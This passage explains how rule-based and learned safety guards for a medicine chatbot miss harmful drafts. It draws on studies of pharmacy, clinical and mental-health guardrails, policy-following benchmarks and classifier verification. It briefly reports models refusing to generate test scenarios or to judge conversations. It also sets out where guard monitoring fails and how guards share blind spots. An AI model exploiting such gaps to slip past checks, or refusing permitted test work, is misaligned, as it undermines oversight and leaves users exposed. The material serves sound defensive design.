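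For the robot, the paper reports a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%. Precision normally means the share of blocked actions that were dangerous, and recall the share of dangerous actions that the rules blocked. But the paper also describes the 95.56% as the share of risky cases that the rules caught, which would make it the recall. So it is unclear whether the rules missed about 4% of the dangerous actions or about 29%.

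**Pharmacy directions.** *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a figure closer to real traffic. Its system, MEDIC, helps technicians at Amazon Pharmacy turn a prescriber's notes into clear directions such as "take one tablet by mouth once daily". A language model extracts parts such as the dose and frequency, and rules assemble them into a sentence. Five guardrails stop the system from suggesting anything if, for instance, the frequency is missing, a part has two values, or the result contradicts the pharmacy's medicine database.

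On 1,200 real directions, the guardrails stopped about 20% of suggestions. Pais and colleagues rounded this share to the nearest multiple of 20% for confidentiality, so the true figure could be from 10% to 30%. The share measures how often the rules fired, not how often they lacked a case. Some directions that the guardrails let through still contained errors, but the published results report these only as ratios between systems.

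The researchers compared MEDIC with a model trained on 1.5 million directions that didn't have MEDIC's guardrails. Over all 1,200 directions, the other model made about 1.5 times as many errors that a pharmacist would have to catch. But on the directions where MEDIC made a suggestion, the other model made only 0.58 times as many. These ratios suggest that MEDIC was safer because it made no suggestion on the difficult directions, while the other model answered them with misplaced confidence.

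When Amazon put MEDIC into use, pharmacists caught 33% fewer errors in directions than with the previous system. This before-and-after comparison covered whole systems, so it does not show how much the guardrails contributed. The study also left out directions with more than one dose or frequency, such as one tablet in the morning and two at night. These make up less than 2% of directions but are more prone to error. A system can therefore cover most traffic and still miss the cases where mistakes are more likely.

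**Drug-safety reports.** A rule can also catch every instance of the error it covers while most errors are of other kinds. Hakim, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings*, used a language model to translate Japanese reports of side effects into English. Their strictest guardrail compares the drug names in the two texts and flags any name that appears in only one of them. In a random sample of 20 reports, it caught every drug name the model had invented.

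Twenty reports are too few to show that the rule never fails. If each had contained one invented name and the rule had caught all twenty, the result would still be consistent with a miss rate of up to 14%. The rule also missed some misspelled names when the correct spelling appeared elsewhere in the same translation.

Experts reviewed 210 of the translations and judged 73 (35%) clinically accurate. They found wrong dates or times in 135 and a wrong dosage in 34. Comparing drug names detects neither kind of error. Hakim and colleagues used a small translation model, and a current one would probably make fewer errors. They also compared the names of side effects, but this often failed to find a match even in human translations, possibly because many side effects have ordinary words as names.

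**Clinical advice.** Wu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about harmful outputs that no rule covers. With Llama 3.1 70B, the rate of violations of their guard's own safety rules was 0.0% on the 2,935 hospital scenarios when the guard could hand doubtful outputs to a clinician. An emergency physician who did not know the guard's verdicts then reviewed 30 outputs it had allowed and rated 5 as potentially harmful, including 2 as potentially catastrophic. All 5 contained clinical reasoning errors, such as misreading a laboratory result, that none of the guard's five checks could detect.

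Five out of 30 is 17%, but with so few outputs the 95% interval runs from 7% to 34%, and there was only one reviewer. The contrast with 0.0% matters more than the exact figure. A team that measures a guard's failures with the guard's own rules will miss every failure the rules don't cover. The staff in the running example should therefore have a pharmacist read a random sample of the drafts that the guard passes, including those for which R3 or R4 gave a definite verdict.

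### Generating test situations

A traffic sample contains only cases that have already occurred, and before release there is no traffic. The staff can partly make up for this by asking a language model to invent users' messages and draft replies that might cause trouble, such as drafts that bring two rules into conflict or questions about the medicine that the three facts cannot describe. They would then run these through the extractor and the rules, and have the pharmacist read any that get no verdict or a strange one.

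In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) did something similar on a large scale with model specifications, the documents in which AI companies set out how their models should behave. The principles in these documents are written in ordinary language, but they can conflict or leave cases open just as if-then rules can.

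One study drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of more than 3,000 values, such as "diplomatic cooperation". Three language models wrote requests whose answers would have to sacrifice one value in a pair for the other. The models also wrote variants in which the user already leaned towards one side, because neutral requests were often too easy to answer. This produced over 410,000 scenarios.

There were too many scenarios to read, so Zhang and colleagues used disagreement between models to find the interesting ones. Twelve models answered each request, and another model scored how strongly each answer favoured each value, from 0 to 6. If the scores varied widely, the specification may have given the models too little guidance. The researchers then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's specification, with three language models judging by majority vote. They did this for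 1,000 random scenarios and for 1,000 on which the five models disagreed strongly.

| Verdict on the five answers | Random scenarios | Strong disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| All five complied | 76.1% | 17.9% |
| At least one did not clearly comply | 23.9% | 82.1% |
| None clearly complied | 1.1% | 5.1% |

The scenarios in which all five models failed are the most useful for finding faults in the specification itself, because the specification may have left no acceptable answer. For example, a user may ask for information that could be dangerous but is also useful in research. Answering would break the specification's safety restrictions, and refusing would break its principle of assuming good intentions.

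Other scenarios exposed missing distinctions in the specification. When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, all the models refused to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested safer ways to stay protected. The judges rated all the answers as compliant because the specification did not distinguish between them. The equivalent in a rule guard would be a missing fact.

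The researchers designed every scenario to force a conflict, so none of these percentages estimates a rate in real traffic. The percentages also depend heavily on the judges, who agreed on only 68% to 77% of answers. Among the scenarios with the most disagreement, all five models failed in 9.7% by majority verdict and in 49.4% if one judge's objection was enough. The judges often differed over what a principle meant, for example, whether a school science plan that leaves out evolution is factually accurate. A team whose judges split this way should clarify the rule before counting violations.

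Generated tests also have gaps. Each of the three models that wrote the scenarios tended towards particular topics, which is one reason to use several. Safety measures also blocked many requests for scenarios about biological and chemical dangers, so the data set contains too few of them. A medicine company might likewise find that a model refuses to write a draft about a deliberate overdose, the test its guard most needs, and a pharmacist would have to write it instead.

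The staff can use the traffic sample to judge how common a generated situation is. Suppose the model generates one in which a user wants to give the tablets to a dog. If 12 of the 2,000 sampled conversations involve a pet, the situation makes up about 0.6% of traffic and probably needs its own fact. If none do, the upper bound is again 0.15%, or about one conversation in 670, and whether to add a fact depends on how much harm one wrong answer could do.

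## Adding a learned guard for the uncovered cases

Staff can learn from a traffic sample that 27% of the chatbot's drafts reach the uncovered case, and a pharmacist who reads passed drafts will find some that R3 or R4 should not have let through. Writing and checking rules for all of these takes time, and new situations will still arise that no rule covers. A learned guard can judge such drafts in the meantime because it can return a verdict without a matching rule.

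### How a learned guard reaches a verdict

Some learned guards are classifiers with fixed categories. According to *Llama Guard* (2023), which presents a guard model from Meta, developers of such a classifier first need a taxonomy of risks, which become its categories, and guidelines for what is and isn't allowed in each one. They then train a model on labelled examples. The model scores each new text, and the guard flags the text if the score is above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more violations but also causes more false alarms.

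Other learned guards read a written policy together with the conversation. *MindGuard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026) calls these flexible-policy guards and the first kind fixed-policy guards. Staff can change a flexible guard by editing the policy document, while a fixed one has to be retrained. The large reasoning models that handle complicated policies best are also slower and cost more to run.

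Both kinds of learned guard give a verdict even where nobody has written a rule, because they calculate it from the text. If a draft recommends a tablet together with the company's hot lemon drink, a learned guard may detect the double dose even though no fact records the second product. The verdict can still be wrong. A classifier whose categories are violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm would probably rate a draft that recommends an adult dose for a child as safe, because the mistake fits none of those categories. A program can list the cases that a rule table leaves uncovered, but there is no such list for a learned guard, which may give a confident score to a kind of draft that its training never included.

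Missing information limits a learned guard too. In the running example's uncovered case, the user may have written "he's seven" earlier in the conversation, and a guard that reads the whole conversation could catch that even if the extractor missed it. If nobody has said who the medicine is for, the guard can only guess, and the sensible verdict is still a referral or a question.

### How well models apply a written policy

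In *SafePyramid*, a June 2026 benchmark from ByteDance and the University of Melbourne, a model receives a conversation and a policy and must identify every rule that the conversation violates. The benchmark has 1,000 conversations in ten areas, such as privacy and fraud, and each conversation has three policies. The 3,000 policies contain 61,699 different rules.

At the first level, the model can judge each rule separately. A policy has about 16 rules, and many relate to the conversation's topic but don't apply to it. The second level adds exceptions, which waive a rule, and conditions, which make one stricter, for a total of about 29 rules. For example, a reply about a person's location data may break no rule until a condition requires written consent for research. The third level has policies of this kind with about 33 rules each, rewritten in invented terms so that the model cannot rely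 on what it already knows about safety.

The table gives the percentage of conversations for which each model listed exactly the right rules after reading the whole policy. The last two rows are guard models, and the others are general language models.

| Model | Single rules | Dependent rules | New frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1 | 30.4 | 13.7 |
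| Kimi K2.6 | 50.4 | 29.6 | 12.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.8 | 30.1 | 10.6 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 45.4 | 30.6 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 41.0 | 30.2 | 13.1 |
| Hunyuan HY3 Preview | 39.2 | 31.9 | 11.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 Max Preview | 51.9 | 24.8 | 10.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 48.7 | 20.3 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 52.7 | 19.3 | 3.5 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 120B | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 36.8 | 2.3 | 0.0 |

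The paper calls GPT-5.5 the best model because it has the highest average score on a measure that gives credit for near misses. But Claude Opus 4.7 does better on exact matches at two of the three levels.

A single wrong rule makes an exact match fail. If errors on different rules were independent, GPT-5.5's scores of 54.0% on 16 rules and 35.3% on 29 rules would both mean that it judged about 96% of individual rules correctly. The drop from the first level to the second may therefore come largely from the longer policies. The third level is harder by this measure too, at about 94% per rule.

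The researchers also had models judge one rule at a time and then combined the answers. This let them include three more guard models, which cannot return a list of violated rules.

| Model, judging one rule at a time | Single rules | Dependent rules | New frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 120B | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 37.5 | 28.4 | 5.2 |
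| FlexGuard-Qwen3-8B | 26.7 | 6.2 | 1.4 |
| DynaGuard-8B | 6.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| ShieldLM-14B-Qwen | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The larger GPT-OSS-Safeguard model rose from 2.0% to 42.3% on dependent rules. GPT-5.5 gained 16 points on dependent rules but lost 6 on single rules, so its average hardly changed. Part of the gain comes from the researchers having already identified which parts of the policy mattered for each rule. The method also requires a separate judgment for each of about 29 rules, instead of a single reading of the policy.

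More reasoning helped mainly with the harder policies. GPT-5.5's partial-credit score was 5.5 points higher at its highest reasoning setting than at its lowest on the second level, and 14.5 points higher on the third. When policies contained exceptions, models often applied one because of a single phrase and overlooked context that ruled it out. For example, if a policy allows a higher dose on a doctor's advice, a medicine guard could waive the limit just because the reply mentions a doctor.

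These scores don't measure how often a guard misses a bad reply. The average conversation violates about six rules, so a guard could list the wrong ones and still be right to block the reply. The labels may also contain errors, because language models wrote the conversations and policies and voted on the correct answers. Experts agreed with over 90% of the answers they sampled, but if even 1% of the rule labels were wrong, a perfect guard would score only about 72% on policies with 33 rules. Stronger models have come out since June and may score higher.

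The *SafePyramid* scores leave out conversations that a model refused to judge, which were 7.9% of the total for GPT-5.5. A refusal leaves the draft without a verdict, so the guard still needs a default. *SafePyramid* also tests only rules that a policy contains. Its third level comes closest to an uncovered case because the rules there are unlike anything in the models' training. All ten general language models did worst on that level.

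### What a formal guarantee covers

A solver can prove that a rule set behaves correctly in every case in its table. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) look for a comparable proof for learned guards. They cannot check every possible text, so they check a region inside the classifier.

A classifier of the type they study first turns a text into a long list of numbers, x<sub>1</sub> to x<sub>d</sub>. Its last step multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. A higher sum always gives a higher score. Kezins and colleagues run known toxic texts through the classifier and draw a box around the resulting points, so that each x<sub>i</sub> has a lowest value l<sub>i</sub> and a highest value u<sub>i</sub>. The lowest sum anywhere in the box is then

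Σ min(w<sub>i</sub>l<sub>i</sub>, w<sub>i</sub>u<sub>i</sub>) + b

If the score at this worst corner is above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box, and the proof is complete.

An invented classifier takes two inputs, with weights of 2 and −1, no constant and a threshold of 0.5. If the first input ranges from 1 to 3 and the second from 0 to 4, the lowest score is at the corner (1, 4), where the weighted sum is −2 and the score is about 0.12. This is below the threshold, so the classifier would let some points in the box through. If the second input only went up to 1, the lowest sum would be 1 and the lowest score about 0.73, so the whole box would be safe because the classifier would let none of its points through.

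Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, and built boxes from 10,000 toxic texts. Every box contained points that the classifier would pass. Such a point need not correspond to any text, because a box also encloses empty space between the examples. But the classifiers gave some of the original toxic texts scores as low as 0.002. Any box around a misjudged text must fail, so ordinary testing had already exposed the problem.

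They also fitted a smooth probability distribution to the toxic points and calculated that 90% of it lies above the threshold for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. BERT reached 100% when they lowered its threshold from 0.48 to 0.13, but their accuracy figures imply that false alarms rose from 6 to 59 of 100 harmless texts.

Even a successful proof would cover only the classifier's last step, so it would not establish that a new toxic text will land inside the region. With Llama, which did best in ordinary tests, a single box captured just 23% of the toxic texts that the researchers had held back. A type of harm missing from the examples gets no region at all, just as a rule table does not cover situations nobody listed. A medicine company that built a region from known bad drafts would have no guarantee about drafts that recommend two products, unless the examples included some.

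### Misses and false alarms in mental-health guards

Measured error rates are more useful for choosing a guard, and some of the most detailed come from mental health. There, a miss is a crisis the guard fails to flag, and a false alarm is a harmless message it flags.

Farinhas and colleagues built MindGuard, a pair of small classifiers, at the health company Sword Health. Psychologists played patients in conversations with a chatbot, and three other psychologists labelled the messages. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025; journal version 2026) tested a crisis filter from Verily, another health company, on 1,800 simulated messages and 794 human-written ones from an NVIDIA data set. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026), Areias, Botelho and colleagues, also mostly from Sword Health, added a reasoning model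 to confirm a classifier's alarms and tested the two together on 662 simulated conversations.

| Guard | Test | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindGuard 8B | Psychologists as patients | 10% | 3.1% |
| MindGuard 8B, lower threshold | Psychologists as patients | 5% | 5.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Psychologists as patients | 10% | 6.6% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 120B | Psychologists as patients | 10% | 8.4% |
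| Verily filter | Simulated messages | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Verily filter | Human-written messages | 1.8% | 14.1% |
| OpenAI moderation model | Simulated messages | 58.1% | 0.1% |
| OpenAI moderation model | Human-written messages | 11.8% | 10.1% |
| NVIDIA guard | Simulated messages | 24.1% | 24.4% |
| NVIDIA guard | Human-written messages | 9.3% | 11.4% |
| Classifier with second check | Simulated conversations | 8% | 15% |

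For the first four rows, Farinhas and colleagues fixed the share of misses and compared the false alarms. Only about 42 of the 1,134 messages (3.7%) were unsafe, so missing 10% of them instead of 5% means missing about two more messages. At the 10% setting, MindGuard 8B would catch about 38 unsafe messages and flag about 34 safe ones, so nearly half its alarms would be false.

The Verily filter's figures depend heavily on the test. In the simulated set, 91% of the crisis messages stated the danger outright, and the harmless ones were about things like insurance and appointments. The filter wrongly flagged 0.8% of the harmless messages in that set, but 14.1% of those in the human-written set. If 20 of every 1,000 real messages involved a crisis, the filter would flag nearly all 20, but it would also flag about 138 harmless ones, so only one alarm in eight would be real. Nelson and colleagues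 conclude that people need to review the alarms. The OpenAI and NVIDIA guards are general-purpose and do not cover all the kinds of crisis in the simulated set, which explains some of their misses.

Synthetic tests can overstate how well other guards work too. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) measures the probability that a guard scores an unsafe conversation higher than a safe one, so random guessing would get 0.5. The smallest Llama Guard 3 model scored near 1.0 on synthetic conversations but only 0.695 on human-written ones, while Qwen3Guard stayed at 0.997.

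For these results, all the guards in the table judged users' messages. A team that knows a user is in danger can tell which replies need care, but not whether a particular reply is acceptable. The rates therefore don't show how well a guard would check medicine doses in a chatbot's drafts.

### When both guards miss the same draft

Suppose 1,000 drafts violate the company's policy and the rules miss 10% of them, or 100. A learned guard that misses 15% of violations then checks those 100. If its misses are independent of the rules' misses, 15 drafts get through, and the combined miss rate is 0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5%.

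The 15% is an average over all violations, though, and the 100 that the rules missed may be harder than average. If the learned guard misses 60 of those 100, then 60 of the 1,000 violations get through both guards, a combined rate of 6%. The learned guard's overall miss rate would still be 15% if it also missed 90 of the other 900. A company that tested the two guards separately would measure 10% and 15%, which are consistent with any combined rate from 0% to 10%.

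Hand-written rules and learned guards are likely to miss some of the same messages when the wording is indirect. A text pattern for "overdose" will not match a remark about stockpiling pills, and learned models also have trouble with such remarks. In *InvisibleBench* (2025), four language models recognised an average of 36.9% of direct crisis statements and 13.8% of indirect ones. Another language model scored the answers, and the paper calls these results provisional. ROOST's *Mila's Suicide Prevention Guardrail* reports that its guard was nearly perfect on 1,200 synthetic examples but missed about 11% of a smaller set of indirect and coded ones.

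*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) measured the overlap between two safeguards in 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot. A classifier watches for signs of suicide or self-harm, and the chatbot's own model is separately trained to offer crisis resources. Clinicians confirmed 80 conversations in which the classifier had missed such signs. The chatbot had offered resources in 77 of them and failed to do so in the other 3 (3.75%).

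That small overlap is a lower bound. Clinicians read only conversations that a language model had flagged and the classifier had not, so they never saw any that all the models missed. The reported overall failure rate of 0.38% comes from dividing the three failures by all 800 flagged conversations, including 264 in which clinicians found no risk. Excluding those gives a rate of 0.56%. Most of the researchers work for Ash's developer.

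One conversation suggests why the overlap was small. A user had explained a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and later used only the symbols. The classifier did not react to the symbols, but the chatbot's model connected them with the explanation and offered help. Two guards are more likely to make different mistakes if they work from different information. So in the running example, the learned guard should read the conversation and the draft, because it would repeat every extraction error if it saw only the three extracted facts.

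The staff can measure the overlap in their own traffic by running the learned guard on violations that a pharmacist found among drafts the rules had passed. If the guard misses 24 of 40, its estimated miss rate on these violations is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 45% to 74%. That interval is wide, but it excludes the 15% expected if the guard's misses were independent of the rules' misses.

### How false alarms add up

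A second guard also adds false alarms. If the rules stop 5% of harmless drafts and the learned guard stops 8%, and the two errors are independent, together they stop 1 − 0.95 × 0.92 = 12.6%. The total can't exceed 13%, and it would be 8% if the learned guard also stopped every harmless draft that the rules stop.

Long conversations also make false alarms more likely. MindGuard's test conversations had about 17 user messages each. If each message had a 3.1% chance of a false alarm, about 41% of harmless conversations (1 − 0.969<sup>17</sup>) would trigger at least one. The true figure would be lower if false alarms clustered in the same conversations.

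The effect on users depends on what happens when only one guard flags a draft. The table below applies the invented rates above to 10,000 drafts, of which 200 are violations. In the "overlapping" column, the learned guard misses 60% of the violations that the rules miss. The last row assumes the reviewer makes no mistakes.

| Arrangement | Violations sent, independent | Violations sent, overlapping | Harmless drafts blocked | Drafts to review |
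|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 20 | 20 | 490 | 0 |
| Block if either guard objects | 3 | 12 | 1,235 | 0 |
| Block only if both object | 47 | 38 | 39 | 0 |
| A person decides when they disagree | 3 | 12 | 39 | about 1,200 |

Blocking a draft when either guard flags it suits a chatbot whose mistakes can injure someone, but here it withholds more than 1,200 harmless drafts to stop at most 17 more violations than the rules alone.

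Requiring both guards to object can work well if the second is good at recognising the first one's false alarms. Areias and colleagues report that, on messages from the NVIDIA data set, their second check cut false alarms from 10.0% to 1.6%, while misses rose only from 11.2% to 12.3%. It dismissed about five in six false alarms and hardly any real ones. Independent guards with the rates in the table would dismiss far more real alarms.

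### Rules first, then the learned guard

The simplest arrangement keeps every verdict the rules give and calls the learned guard only when no rule fires. In the running example, the guard would read only the 27% of drafts in the uncovered case. This saves computing time, limits the new false alarms to those drafts, and leaves every other verdict traceable to a rule.

It also leaves out many of the drafts that need a second look. A violation can get past the rules because no rule fires, or because R3 or R4 passes it on a wrong or missing fact. Suppose 40 of the 100 missed violations are in the uncovered case and R3 or R4 passes the other 60. The learned guard never reads those 60. If it misses 15% of the 40, or 6, then 66 violations reach users and the combined miss rate is 6.6%. The 1.5% rate holds only if the learned guard reads every draft that the rules would send.

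The staff could therefore have the learned guard read all of those drafts, but allow it only to make the verdict stricter. If it could also overrule R1, one misreading could release an excessive dose. For drafts in the uncovered case, the staff need to decide whether a "safe" verdict from the learned guard is enough to send a dose to a patient of unknown age. The pharmacist's answer was a referral, so they should write that as a rule and keep the learned guard for situations no one has considered.

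Some systems instead put rules first to reduce a classifier's work. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that finds crisis messages for a telehealth provider by filtering messages for keywords before a classifier judges them. The classifier has fewer messages to judge, but it cannot catch a crisis message that the filter has already discarded.

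### Sending disagreements to a person

The number of drafts people must read depends on how often the guards disagree. In *aipsy-judge* (2026), three language models judged whether each of 3,000 items contained a crisis and split on 204, or 6.8%. At that rate, a company that sent every split to a person would have 680 to review for every 10,000 replies, which would take over 11 hours at a minute each. Rules and a learned guard can disagree far more. In the mental-health study by Lyu and colleagues, the guard and the language-model judge disagreed on 65% of conversations. If the staff find a rate like that, they should look for the cause before hiring reviewers.

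A review of disagreements cannot catch a violation that both guards pass. In the table above, overlap raises the number of such violations from 3 to 12 and lowers the number of violations that reach the reviewer from 44 to 26. Reviewers would see fewer violations and might conclude that the guards were working better.

*Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support* (Shukla, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) examines Supportiv, a service that runs small group chats, each with a trained moderator and a classifier that alerts the moderator to possible suicidal thoughts. In records of 169,181 chats from 2024, the classifier was faster than the moderator in 78% of cases of passive suicidal thoughts and 81% of cases with active intent. Moderators followed up about 71 seconds after an alert.

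The moderators did not depend on the classifier, because they were already reading the chat and could start the crisis procedure themselves. A reviewer who sees only disagreements cannot step in on the other cases. Everyone who wrote the study works or used to work at Supportiv, and the moderators' judgments settled the final classifications, so the study does not independently measure how many cases both the moderators and the classifier missed. The arrangement is also expensive to copy. A medicine chatbot has no moderator in each conversation, and a user whose draft is waiting for review may need an answer within minutes.

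### Turning findings into rules

The staff can also use the learned guard to find where to write the next rule. They collect the drafts that only the learned guard blocked, and the pharmacist reads them. False alarms go into a test set for the learned guard. If several real violations share a feature, the staff can write a fact and a rule for it.

Suppose the learned guard keeps blocking drafts that recommend the tablet with the lemon drink. The staff add the fact "second product with the same ingredient" and write R6, which refers the user to a pharmacist if there is a second product. R6 applies to 18 of the 54 cases in the enlarged table and contradicts another rule in 16 of them, 11 of which had no conflict before. For example, if the user also has a warning symptom, R6 refers them to a pharmacist but R2 calls a member of staff. R3 still passes a draft when the second product is "unknown".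 A rule checker finds the conflicts, but the pharmacist has to resolve each one and decide how to handle the unknown value before R6 goes live.

The staff should then rerun their stored conversations, because the new fact gives the extractor a new question to answer. They should also test R6 on drafts other than those that inspired it, because it may be too narrow, like some of the rules that OpenAI's o1 wrote for Wang and colleagues. For example, it might cover the lemon drink but not a cold remedy.

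If the staff also add R6 to the learned guard's policy, the rule guard and the learned guard may still apply it differently. Lyu and colleagues put the self-injury trigger into both their rules and their judge's instructions. In 36 conversations, a self-harm context was the only trigger for the rule guard's crisis check, and the judge reported no violation. The extractor may have been wrong about some of those contexts, so these disagreements do not show whether the rule guard or the judge was right.

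New rules of this kind do not by themselves lower the combined miss rate. Of the 100 violations that the original rules miss, the learned guard catches 85. If the staff write rules that cover 60 of those 85, the rules now miss only 40, but the same 15 drafts still get past both guards. The learned guard's miss rate on the violations left to it rises from 15% to 37.5%, although the guard itself has not changed. The company gains verdicts that it can trace and check, and it depends less on the learned guard. To reduce the 15, the pharmacist has to look for violations that neither guard reported by reading a random sample of the drafts that both passed.
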